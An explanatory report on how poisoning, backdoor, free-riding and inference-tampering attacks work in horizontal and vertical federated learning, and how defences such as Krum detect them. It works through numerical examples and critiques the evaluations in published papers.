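# Detecting Malicious Participants in Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning

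## How does federated learning work, and what can a malicious participant do?

Federated learning lets several people or organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Every participant computes something from its data and sends only the result to a coordinating server, which combines the results into a model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were working on models for mobile phones, where the most useful training data, such as typed messages and photographs, is also what people least want to upload. Companies and hospitals have since adopted the idea, chiefly because of privacy law and a reluctance to hand records to competitors.

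The drawback is that the server has to combine contributions from participants whose data it cannot inspect. A malicious participant can send a false contribution to degrade the model or cause it to make a specific kind of error, and the server must recognise the contribution without the data that would show it to be false. How well it can do this depends heavily on what each participant holds.

The participants' combined data can be treated as a single table, with a row for each record and a column for each feature. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) classifies federated learning by how this table is divided among the participants. In horizontal federated learning, each participant, or client, holds different records with the same features. In vertical federated learning, each participant, or party, holds different features of the same records. If $X_i$ stands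 for the features that participant $i$ holds and $I_i$ for its record identifiers, the horizontal case is $X_i = X_j,\ I_i \neq I_j$ for every pair of participants, and the vertical case is $X_i \neq X_j,\ I_i = I_j$. In both cases, the aim is a model nearly as accurate as one trained on the whole table.

### A round of horizontal training

The usual example, which *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) also gives, is a group of healthcare providers that record similar things about different patients. Suppose some hospitals want a neural network that predicts a diagnosis from a standard set of measurements. The network's weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, hold what it has learned. The server sets their starting values. Each round of the procedure that McMahan and colleagues call Federated Averaging then goes as follows.

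1. The server chooses the clients for the round and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$. With millions of phones it would choose a small random fraction. A handful of hospitals would normally all take part.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own records. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the prediction error $\ell$, that is, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. It may go through its records several times.
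3. Each client sends its changed weights back. This message is the update.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is what client $k$ sent, $n_k$ is the number of records it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. Three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients would contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 of the new model. The server then sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

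Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own sample of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all participants the same model. Letting clients take many training steps between messages also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with a baseline of one step per round. However, this makes malicious clients harder to detect, because the server receives only the result of each client's training and not the intermediate steps.

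The averaging formula also does not limit the size of a client's contribution. Even the smallest hospital, with its weight of 0.1, can push the new model a given distance in any direction by sending weights that lie ten times that distance away in the same direction. Each client also reports its own $n_k$.

Even honest clients send updates that differ from one another, because their data differ. A cancer centre and a rural clinic, for example, see different patients. Researchers call such uneven client data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), and it regularly causes problems for methods that look for outliers.

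When training ends, every client has a complete copy of the model and can use it without asking anybody.

### A round of vertical training

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict the risk of insuring an applicant. A health centre and a maker of wearable devices serve many of the same customers, and each has data about them that the insurer lacks. The insurer is the active party because it holds the labels, which are the known outcomes for past customers. The other two are passive parties, which supply only features. The active party usually also acts as the server.

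The hospitals' procedure does not work here because a wearable maker with step counts and no labels cannot train a whole model by itself, as a hospital with complete rows can. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, written with the US standards institute NIST, explains that participants generally cannot train separate models on different columns and combine them afterwards. The parties therefore train one network in pieces. Each runs a bottom model on its own features, and the insurer also runs the top model, which turns the bottom models' outputs into a prediction.

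Before training, the parties must find the customers they have in common. They do this by private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that tells them which identifiers appear on all their lists and reveals nothing about the others. (It does reveal the matches. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, describe attempts to hide those too, at extra cost.) Training then repeats these steps:

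1. The insurer picks a small batch of matched customers and sends their identifiers to the other parties.
2. Each party runs its own features for those customers through its bottom model. The result for each customer is an embedding, a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader, and the party sends it to the insurer.
3. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them to the top model, which makes a prediction.
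4. The insurer compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the top model. It also works out, for every number in every embedding, how the error would change if that number rose slightly. These are the gradients, and it sends each party its own share of them.
5. Each party uses its gradients to adjust its bottom model.

In symbols, for one customer whose features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ lie with $N$ different parties, the prediction is

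$$\hat{y} = T\big(B_1(x_1), \dots, B_N(x_N)\big)$$

where $B_k$ is party $k$'s bottom model and $T$ is the top model. Step 5 is the chain rule from calculus. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of party $k$'s bottom model and $h_{i,k}$ for its embedding of customer $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{i,k}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

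The insurer supplies the first factor, and the party computes the second from its own data. Neither needs to show the other its features or labels, and a passive party may not know what the model predicts.

After training, no participant holds a whole model, so the parties must repeat the first three steps for each new applicant: the insurer sends an identifier, the others return embeddings, and the top model predicts (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024, *VFLIP*). The wearable maker therefore contributes to every decision for as long as the system runs.

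Some real arrangements are mixed, and the participants have only some records and some features in common. Yang and colleagues imagine a bank in China and an online shop in the United States that share few customers and hold mostly different information about them. They call this federated transfer learning, after the technique of applying what a model learned from one dataset to another. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader name "hybrid". The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit gives a clearer example of combined horizontal and vertical division, in which a payment network holds the transactions and several banks each hold the same account details for their own customers. The data is divided vertically between the network and the banks, and horizontally among the banks.

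### What a malicious participant can do

This report covers misconduct that affects the model or the rewards for building it. A participant that follows the procedure but tries to infer other people's data poses a privacy problem, which is covered in a separate literature.

**Untargeted poisoning** aims to make the model perform worse overall. A client can corrupt its data, for instance by shuffling the labels, or write a false update directly. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since false data reaches the server only as a changed update. Writing the update directly is more powerful because the attacker can skip training and compute whatever message does the most damage. Researchers call a participant that may send anything at all "Byzantine". Vertical training is also vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.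 Liu and colleagues list attacks in which a passive party feeds in noisy or specially distorted samples, or leaves features out.

**Backdoors** are narrower and harder to notice. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, and to behave normally otherwise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of a small visual mark that makes the model label green cars as birds. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so monitoring it will not reveal the attack. The same paper cites Bhagoji and colleagues, who showed that an attacker controlling 10% of the devices can plant a backdoor even when the server runs anomaly detectors.

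A horizontal client owns its labels as well as its features, so it can add the trigger to pictures of green cars and relabel them as birds. A passive party in a vertical system has no labels to change. Cho and colleagues explain that it has to add the trigger during training to records that already have the label it wants, so that the top model learns to associate the two, and then add the trigger to other records at inference. To do this, it must first find out which records have that label. Zhao and colleagues argue that every published attack of this kind assumes some knowledge that a real passive party would lack, such as one correctly labelled example of the target class. This seems a fair complaint and a reason to read reported success rates with some care, though it hardly shows that vertical systems are safe. The passive party also has advantages. It can write the trigger straight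 into the embedding, which doesn't have to represent valid pixels or plausible heart rates, and its embedding is always part of the top model's input at inference.

**Free-riding** is taking the model, or the payment, without doing the work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea of a client that has no data and invents its updates. The simplest method is to send back the model unchanged. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) notes that simple countermeasures will catch this, and studies free-riders that add random changes as a disguise. The motive is strongest where participants compete and the finished model is worth money. Both papers address the horizontal scheme. In the vertical scheme, a passive party could presumably send meaningless embeddings and collect its fee, but it would not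 get a complete model.

**Fake identities**, or Sybils, amplify any of these attacks. One attacker registers as many clients to gain more influence over the average. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which two such clients were enough to make the final model classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. This is mainly a problem for horizontal systems that let any phone join. A vertical federation typically consists of a few organisations that have negotiated terms, and a newcomer needs plausible features for customers whom the others already know. Fake participants are therefore hard to create, though real ones may still collude.

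**Tampering at inference** is a greater threat in the vertical scheme. A horizontal client that feeds altered inputs to its own copy of the model spoils only its own predictions. Because it holds all the weights, it can also study them to design inputs that fool other people's copies, but it must then find a way to get those inputs to them. A passive party in the vertical scheme can tamper with a shared prediction directly. The wearable maker can wait until a particular person applies for insurance and then send whatever embedding pushes the decision its way. It can do this without having planted a backdoor or misbehaved in any other way during training. Liu and colleagues describe work by Pang and colleagues on "adversarial dominating inputs", in which one party's features override everybody else's and determine the output.

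Honest participants can also do damage through faulty software, badly labelled data, or a slow connection that keeps dropping their messages. To the server, a broken client may look just like a hostile one, and most methods in this field identify harmful contributions without determining intent.

### Detection, robust aggregation and recovery

A defender may want three different things, and papers on "defences" do not always keep them apart.

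Robust aggregation limits the harm that a bad contribution can do. Suppose five clients propose values for a single weight of the model: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The fifth client pulls the average up to 2.8, but the median is 1.0. Taking the median blocks the attack in this round, but the server hasn't identified the fifth client as malicious, and that client can try something subtler in the next round. An honest client with unusual patients would also have its contribution ignored, even though the server never judged it to be malicious.

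Detection lets the server identify a suspected participant and then exclude it, withhold its payment or ask it for an explanation. This makes detection more useful but also more dangerous, since the suspect may be innocent. Detection also requires more of the system, because the server must be able to examine contributions one by one. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, using a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the contributions.

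Recovery means getting the right answer despite the attack. It matters most for tampering at inference, because an insurer that detects a false embedding still has to give the applicant a decision. In VFLIP, Cho and colleagues' system, the active party discards the embeddings it judges malicious and uses a separate network to reconstruct the full set from those that remain. A defence can stop the attacker without recovering the right answer. For example, the true answer may be "high risk" and the attacker may want "low risk", but the defended model predicts "medium risk".

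Zhao and colleagues argue that in vertical systems, mitigating the attack is preferable to detection alone. Every party has to take part at inference, so removing one usually means rebuilding the whole system, whereas a horizontal system such as a hospital consortium can drop a client and carry on. They are right about the practical difficulty, but an insurer would presumably still want to know which of its suppliers to stop paying. It should also check whether a vertical detector identifies the malicious party, because Zhao and colleagues define detection as identifying attacked samples (records), and a method can do that without identifying who was responsible.

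### Measuring success

Suppose a detector checks 16 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, and flags 2 of the honest clients and 3 of the malicious ones. Its false alarm rate is the share of honest clients it flagged, 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. Its miss rate is the share of malicious clients it failed to flag, 1 out of 4, or 25%. Many papers instead report the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 75% here.

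Both rates are necessary because overall accuracy can mislead. This detector judged 17 of the 20 clients correctly, or 85%, but a detector that never flags anyone would score 80%. The rates can also mislead when malicious clients are rare. Among 1,000 clients with 10 attackers, the same detector would flag about 124 honest clients and 7 or 8 malicious ones, so more than nine in ten of the clients it flags would be honest.

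The attack success rate measures how often the model produces the output the attacker wants. If 200 test pictures contain the trigger and the model calls 150 of them birds, the rate is 75%. The attack success rate and the miss rate don't always rise and fall together. Catching 3 attackers out of 4 doesn't prevent the backdoor if the fourth can plant it alone, and robust aggregation may bring the attack success rate close to zero without catching anyone.

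The score also depends on which inputs are counted. Many researchers would leave out pictures that actually show birds, since the model should label those as birds anyway. Zhao and colleagues' formula averages over all the true classes, including the target class. With only two classes, an accurate model would then score around 50% even if the attack had no effect, so a score near 50% on a two-class task is not evidence that the backdoor works.

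The unit of counting also changes for vertical systems. With one insurer and two suppliers, a false alarm rate over suppliers could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it would be undefined if both suppliers were malicious. Zhao and colleagues therefore count how many attacked records the detector caught and how many clean ones it flagged by mistake. A 5% false alarm rate in a horizontal study means that one honest client in twenty is flagged, whereas in a vertical study it may mean that one honest prediction in twenty is. An insurer with thousands of applicants would then regularly get false alarms about honest suppliers.

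## What can the server compare and verify in each scheme?

To recognise a false contribution, the server needs something to compare it with. In the horizontal scheme, it can use the other clients' contributions, because every client sends the same kind of update. In the vertical scheme, each party sends something different, so the active party has to rely on all the parties describing the same customers.

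### Comparing updates

The hospitals in the earlier example all train copies of one network, so the 5,000th number in every update is the new value of the same weight. If one hospital raises that weight by 0.02 and another raises it by 0.03, their new values differ by 0.01. The server can combine the differences across all weights into a distance between the two updates. It can then use the distances between clients' updates to group similar clients and look for outliers.

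Comparing clients' models weight by weight depends on all the clients starting each round with the same weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and then the weights at the same position don't correspond. This is probably why averaging worked so badly for the digit-reading networks that started from different random weights.

Each client's update also gives the server a complete model. If the server has some labelled test records, it can measure the model's accuracy on them without the client's help. This test might well expose a client that shuffled its labels, but it probably wouldn't detect a backdoor, because the server doesn't know which trigger to try.

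### Comparing embeddings

Suppose the insurer receives 64 numbers from the wearable maker and 64 from the health centre, all about the same customer. Subtracting one list from the other would be meaningless, because nothing in training makes the third number in one list correspond to the third number in the other. Each party could even have used a different numbering from the start without affecting the predictions. If $h_k$ is party $k$'s embedding and $W_k$ holds the weights that the top model's first layer applies to it, then for any invertible matrix $A$

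$$W_k h_k = (W_k A^{-1})(A h_k)$$

Party $k$ could therefore send $A h_k$ instead of $h_k$, and a top model with suitably adjusted weights would make the same predictions. The distance between two parties' embeddings would change even though neither party had done anything wrong.

One exception is a variant described by Liu and colleagues, in which the top model has no trainable weights and combines the parties' outputs with a fixed function. If that function is a sum, each party's output contributes to the same score, so the active party can compare the sizes of the contributions. Even then, an honest party with very informative features may contribute much more than the others.

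The active party also can't run a passive party's bottom model, since it has neither the weights nor the features. Even if the wearable maker shared its weights, the insurer would have no step counts to feed into the model.

The active party has the labels and, for each record, an embedding from every party. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can check whether these embeddings are consistent with each other. It can learn from past customers which embeddings usually occur together. If the health centre's embedding resembles those of people with severe heart disease and the wearable maker's resembles those of marathon runners, one of them may be false. VFLIP automates this kind of check with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

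Parties usually join a vertical federation because their features add something new, but the more their features differ, the less well one party's embedding predicts another's. A mismatch also doesn't show who is at fault. If the insurer has no features of its own and two suppliers disagree, it may be unable to tell which one is lying. With only one supplier, it could check only against the labels. Vertical federations usually have just two or three participants, according to *Analyzing the Robustness of Decentralized Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning Architectures* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022).

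Consistency checks also require the parties to have matched their records correctly. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin et al., 2025) examined pairs of databases from WikiDBs, a public collection extracted from Wikidata. Among pairs related through shared columns, only 0.2% matched on all their records and another 3.5% on some. These figures probably understate how often a bank and an insurer could match customers, since companies can use identifiers such as phone numbers. But when parties match houses by coordinates or products by description, some of the matches will be wrong. The active party would then see two honestly computed embeddings that are inconsistent because they describe different houses or products.

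During training, the active party can also use the gradients it returns as a test. Suppose it sends a party the gradients $g_i$ for a batch of records and immediately asks for the embeddings of those records again. If the party has taken one small training step of size $\eta$, each embedding will have moved by some amount $\Delta h_i$, and to a close approximation

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta h_i \approx -\eta \left\lVert \sum_i J_i^{\top} g_i \right\rVert^2 \le 0$$

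where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of embedding $i$ with respect to the bottom model's weights. In other words, the embeddings of a party that follows the procedure should move in the direction that lowers the error. A clearly positive sum would be suspicious. In practice, common refinements of gradient descent would blur the result, and a party that trained honestly and cheated only at inference would pass.

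A more direct solution is to verify the party's computation. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes pilot projects that check the integrity of results with cryptographic methods or install software at every participant to monitor messages, but finds no uniform solution. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025) presents a system for auditing whether a passive party carries out its inferences as agreed. If more than 5.4% of inferences are affected, the system detects the tampering with 99.99% probability. That would expose a supplier that tampered routinely, but the guarantee doesn't cover one that altered a single applicant's result.

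The table compares the two schemes in their usual forms.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A full set of changed weights from each client | An embedding of each record from each party |
| Are contributions directly comparable? | Yes, weight by weight | Not between parties, unless the top model simply adds their outputs |
| Typical number of participants | A handful of organisations, or up to millions of devices | Two or three organisations |
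| Who holds the labels? | Each client, for its own records | The active party |
| Can the server test the participant's model? | Yes, if it has test data and can see individual updates | Not separately, without a special auditing system |
| Is the participant needed at inference? | No | Yes, for every prediction |
| Cost of expulsion | Low, although the client's past influence remains | High, because the model usually has to be rebuilt |

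### The cost of expelling a participant

In a horizontal scheme, the server can expel a client by leaving it out of the next average. If it drops the hospital with 6,000 patients, the hospitals with 1,000 and 3,000 patients get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The model no longer learns from the dropped hospital's patients, but the other hospitals still train every part of the network.

However, the expelled client's earlier updates have already shaped the model, and the other clients have kept training from it. A backdoor planted in round 10 may survive the client's expulsion in round 11. Removing this influence is called unlearning. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes methods that the server can carry out alone, using information it stored in earlier rounds, and others that need help from the remaining clients. Methods that involve the remaining clients generally have more potential,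 but they make expulsion more work than it first appears.

In the vertical scheme, expelling a party removes part of the model's input. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture was split between an active and a passive party, and the model they trained together classified 74.53% of test pictures correctly. When the passive party left and the active party replaced the missing embeddings with zeros, accuracy fell to 51.24%, below the 62.84% of a model the active party had trained alone. Sun and colleagues explain that the top model had learned to rely on particular combinations of numbers from both parties.

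An active party can prepare for this. In Sun and colleagues' method, Party-wise Dropout, it randomly ignores a passive party's embeddings during training. With one passive party, ignored with probability $p$, the model learns to minimise

$$(1-p)\,\ell(h_1, h_2) + p\,\ell(h_1, 0)$$

where $h_1$ is the active party's own embedding and $h_2$ the passive party's. The second term trains the model for the day the passive party leaves. This improved accuracy after the departure by more than 8% on CIFAR-10. LASER-VFL, the method in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (2024), goes further and trains predictors for every possible subset of the parties. With three parties there are seven such subsets, so the active party could expel one supplier and switch to the predictor for those that remain.

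Neither method was designed to remove a malicious party's past influence, and that influence is harder to undo in the vertical scheme. The gradients that the insurer sends to the health centre depend on the whole prediction, including the wearable maker's part. False embeddings from the wearable maker can therefore distort the health centre's bottom model as well as the top model. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025) argues that, for this reason, the other parties must take part in unlearning along with the departing party.

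An expelled party also keeps a valuable model. A horizontal client has its latest copy of the whole model, while a passive party has only its bottom model. But the bottom model was trained with the active party's labels, so a dishonest supplier expelled by an insurer could still benefit from that training. Sun and colleagues found that their passive party could add a classifier to its bottom model, train it on just 400 labelled pictures, and reach 58.02% accuracy, compared with 59.73% for a new model trained on its half of the pictures with all the labels.

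### What passive parties can check

The active party may also be dishonest. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) notes that horizontal clients have a simple defence against a dishonest server. They can measure the model's accuracy themselves, because they have labelled data and receive the whole model.

A passive party receives only gradients, and a dishonest active party could use them to train the passive party's bottom model for some other purpose. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek study this problem in split learning, a related method where a client runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. They call the attack "training-hijacking". Attackers have used it to recover clients' private data and to plant backdoors in clients' models. Asking the server to demonstrate the model's accuracy would not expose the attack, because the server could train a separate, honest model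 and demonstrate that instead.

In SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. If the server is training on the agreed task, the resulting gradients should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, since learning the random labels means unlearning the real ones. If the server is ignoring the labels, the gradients should not differ consistently. The client therefore compares the gap between the random-label gradients and the ordinary ones with the gap between two random groups of ordinary gradients.

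Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues point out in *SplitOut* (2023) that a server might recognise the random batches and respond to them honestly. In their newer method, the client first trains the whole network by itself on about 1% of its data to learn what honest gradients look like. It then applies a standard outlier detector to the server's gradients and raises an alarm if most of the recent ones look abnormal. They report almost no false alarms.

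Both methods need labels, which a passive party in a vertical federation doesn't have. The wearable maker would notice if the gradients stopped arriving, but it has little way to tell whether they come from a model of insurance risk or something else. It would also have to take the insurer's word for how accurate the finished model is, even if its fee depended on that accuracy.

### Mixed partitions

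*Hybrid Federated Learning* (2020) treats the horizontal and vertical schemes as special cases of a mixed scheme. In a mixed partition, what the server can compare depends on what each pair of participants shares. If they hold the same features, they can train the same weights, and the server can compare their updates to those weights. If they hold the same records, the server can check whether their embeddings are consistent. If they share neither, the server cannot compare them directly.

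*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Multi-Tier Networks with Vertical and Horizontal Data Partitioning* (Das, Castiglia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a banking group and an insurance group that want to predict credit scores for their common customers. Each group consists of several subsidiaries with different customers and has its own server, called a hub. The hub averages its subsidiaries' updates to the group's part of the model, and the two hubs exchange only embeddings.

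The banking hub can therefore use any horizontal detection method on its own subsidiaries. The insurance hub sees only embeddings, so it can judge whether the banking data looks wrong but can't inspect the updates behind it. It may still narrow down the source, because only one banking subsidiary holds each customer's data. If all the suspicious embeddings belong to customers of the same subsidiary, that subsidiary is the likely source. However, the hubs exchange embeddings only once every several training steps, so some mismatches may come from outdated information.

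The consequences of expelling a participant also fall between those in the two schemes. If the banking hub drops a subsidiary, the other subsidiaries can continue training the banking part of the model. But the group loses the banking data on that subsidiary's customers and can no longer make complete predictions for them.

*Communication-Efficient Hybrid Federated Learning for E-health with Horizontal and Vertical Data Partitioning* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two schemes for medical data, again mainly to make training efficient. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Hybrid Federated Learning* (2022) notes that researchers have studied mixed partitions less than either pure scheme.

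### An experiment with both schemes

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues attacked horizontal and vertical systems built for the same task. They divided MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among seven simulated participants, one of them malicious. In the horizontal system, HoriChain, each participant had different images. In the vertical system, VertiComb, each had four of the 28 rows of pixels in every image. Neither system had a central server. The HoriChain participants passed one model along a chain and trained it in turn, while the VertiComb participants sent embeddings to an active party, as is usual in vertical federated learning. The researchers trained each system three times and averaged the results. They left a third design, VertiChain, out of the later tests because it performed poorly even without an attack.

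In the first attack, the malicious participant reversed the direction of its training steps, reversed them and made them ten times larger, or did no training. Accuracy on the test images was as follows.

| Malicious participant's behaviour | HoriChain | VertiComb |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| No training | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Reversed steps | 91.8% | 14.8% |
| Reversed steps, ten times larger | 10.4% | 10.4% |

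Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy. The HoriChain results make sense if every participant's step is about the same size, since six steps forward and one back leave a net five steps forward, while six forward and ten back leave a net four steps back. In VertiComb, nobody else trains the malicious party's bottom model, so nothing counteracts the reversed steps, and one party with a seventh of the pixels was enough to ruin the whole model.

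The second attack was a backdoor, in which the malicious participant added white strips to some of its training images and gave them a label of its choice. When it did this to 1% or more of its images, both systems misclassified almost every test image with the strips, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 90%. At 0.5%, HoriChain classified 21.1% of the marked images correctly, and VertiComb classified almost none correctly. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the horizontal system is more robust.

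This conclusion seems doubtful for backdoors. A HoriChain participant has about 4,800 training images and a VertiComb participant has part of each of the 33,600 images, so marking 0.5% means about 24 images in HoriChain and 168 in VertiComb. The backdoor also worked almost perfectly in HoriChain at 1%, or about 48 images, which is still far fewer than 168. The VertiComb attacker also had to be the active party, because no other party could change the labels. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about backdoors planted by passive parties, which are the ones an active party would be trying to detect.

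The experiment measured damage and didn't test a method for identifying the attacker. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reveal the backdoor. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues say that the backdoor attacker could be recognised from its relative importance, which is how much the predictions suffer when a participant supplies noise, but they don't report false alarm or miss rates. None of their measures revealed the participant that tampered with its training steps. In VertiComb, the active party could perhaps have identified this participant by sending gradients and asking for the same embeddings again. The embeddings should move in the wrong direction if a party reversed its steps, and shouldn't move at all if it did no training.

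## How can comparing clients with one another expose poisoning?

In the horizontal scheme, the simplest way to use the distances between updates is to trust clients whose updates resemble those of their peers and suspect the rest. Whether this works depends on how many clients are malicious and how much the honest ones differ, neither of which the server can observe.

### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average is safe from even a single malicious client. They wanted a rule that would pick one client's update instead. An obvious choice is the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker but not two who cooperate. One attacker can send an update so distant that it pulls the centre of all the updates away from the honest clients, and the other can send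 an update near the new centre, which the rule selects.

Their solution, Krum, leaves the most distant updates out of each client's score. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) If there are $n$ clients and the server assumes that $f$ of them are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's update and $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it. The server adopts the update with the lowest score.

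Suppose five clients each propose a single number, and the server assumes one attacker. Each client's score then depends on its $5-1-2=2$ nearest neighbours.

| Client's update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (or 1.3) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
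| −4.0 (malicious) | 0.9 and 1.0 | 24.01 + 25.00 = 49.01 |

Krum picks 1.0, close to the honest clients' average of 1.075. The plain average of all five clients is 0.06. The malicious client also has by far the worst score, so the server could use the scores to identify it correctly.

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, which allows up to one attacker among 5 clients, 8 among 20 and 23 among 50. Under this condition every client has at least one honest neighbour, so malicious clients can't get low scores just by resembling each other. Each client also has $f+1$ non-neighbours, and at least one of these is honest because there are only $f$ attackers. Therefore, if a malicious update is among an honest client's neighbours, some honest update is at least as far from that client's update.

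### The honest outlier

Suppose the updates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 3.0 and 0.8. The client that sent 3.0 is an honest hospital with unusual patients, and the one that sent 0.8 is malicious.

| Client's update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 3.0 (honest) | 1.1 and 1.0 | 3.61 + 4.00 = 7.61 |
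| 0.8 (malicious) | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |

Krum breaks the tie in favour of the lower-numbered client and again picks 1.0. But the honest outlier now has the worst score, and the malicious client scores the same as the client that sent 1.1. If the server expelled the worst scorer, its false alarm rate would be 25% and its miss rate 100%. It would also get a worse model than if it kept everyone, because the honest clients' average is 1.5 and removing the outlier lowers the overall average from 1.36 to 0.95.

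There is only one attacker here, as the server assumed, so the count isn't the problem. The guarantee has a second condition, which is that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution with a small enough spread:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the spread, meaning the typical distance of an honest update from $g$, and $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $f$. For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so the spread must be less than 24% of the gradient's length. If we treat the honest average as the true gradient, the spread is about 16% in the first example and 67% in the second. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, the limit falls to about 10%. The condition also becomes harder to meet near the end of training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain.

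*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant of Krum that discards the $f$ farthest updates instead of $f+1$ and needs only $f<n/2$. The squared distance between its choice and the honest average is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean. For five clients and one attacker, $\kappa$ is 8. This puts the variant's choice within 0.42 of the honest average in the first example, but only within 2.46 in the second. The more the honest clients differ, the less the guarantee is worth.

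### How many attackers?

Krum also requires a majority of the clients to be honest, as do most methods that compare peers. If the server receives one tight group of updates around 1 and another around −1, it can use only the sizes of the groups to judge which one is malicious.

Even if most clients are honest, most of those picked for a given round may not be. Suppose a fifth of a large population of phones is malicious and the server picks ten at random for each round. Krum can then tolerate up to three attackers, but about one round in eight will contain four or more.

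The server must also supply $f$. Krum selects a single update without flagging any client as malicious. Its variant Multi-Krum is closer to detection because it removes the $f$ clients with the worst scores and averages the remaining updates. If $f$ is too low, attackers get through, and if it is too high, the server removes honest clients in every round. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses how Krum and similar rules perform when the server has only an estimate of $f$.

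In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) show how much accuracy a model can lose when the server removes the wrong number of clients. They divided images of colorectal tissue at random among ten simulated clients and trained a classifier for twelve rounds. When three clients misbehaved in every round and Multi-Krum removed three, it made no mistakes. They then let four clients misbehave, each with a probability of 75% per round, so the expected number was still three. All four would misbehave together in about 32% of rounds, and a server that removes three must then let one through. When the misbehaving clients reversed the direction of their updates, Multi-Krum's miss rate was 12.3% and its false alarm rate 9.6%. The final model classified 13.8% of test images correctly, compared with 93.3% when the same three clients misbehaved in every round.

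ASMR, the method Konstantin and colleagues propose, doesn't need the number of attackers. The server measures the angles between clients' models, ranks the clients by how isolated they are, and cuts the ranking at its widest gap. It made no mistakes in the test where attackers reversed their updates and their number changed. However, every ranking has a widest gap, so this rule would remove somebody even if all the clients were honest. The experiment hardly tested that case, since all four clients would be honest in only about 0.4% of rounds. Konstantin and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't cooperate, and they say they have yet to test the method on uneven client data.

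### Clustering

Clustering also avoids the need to set the number of attackers in advance. The server sorts the updates into groups and treats the largest group as honest.

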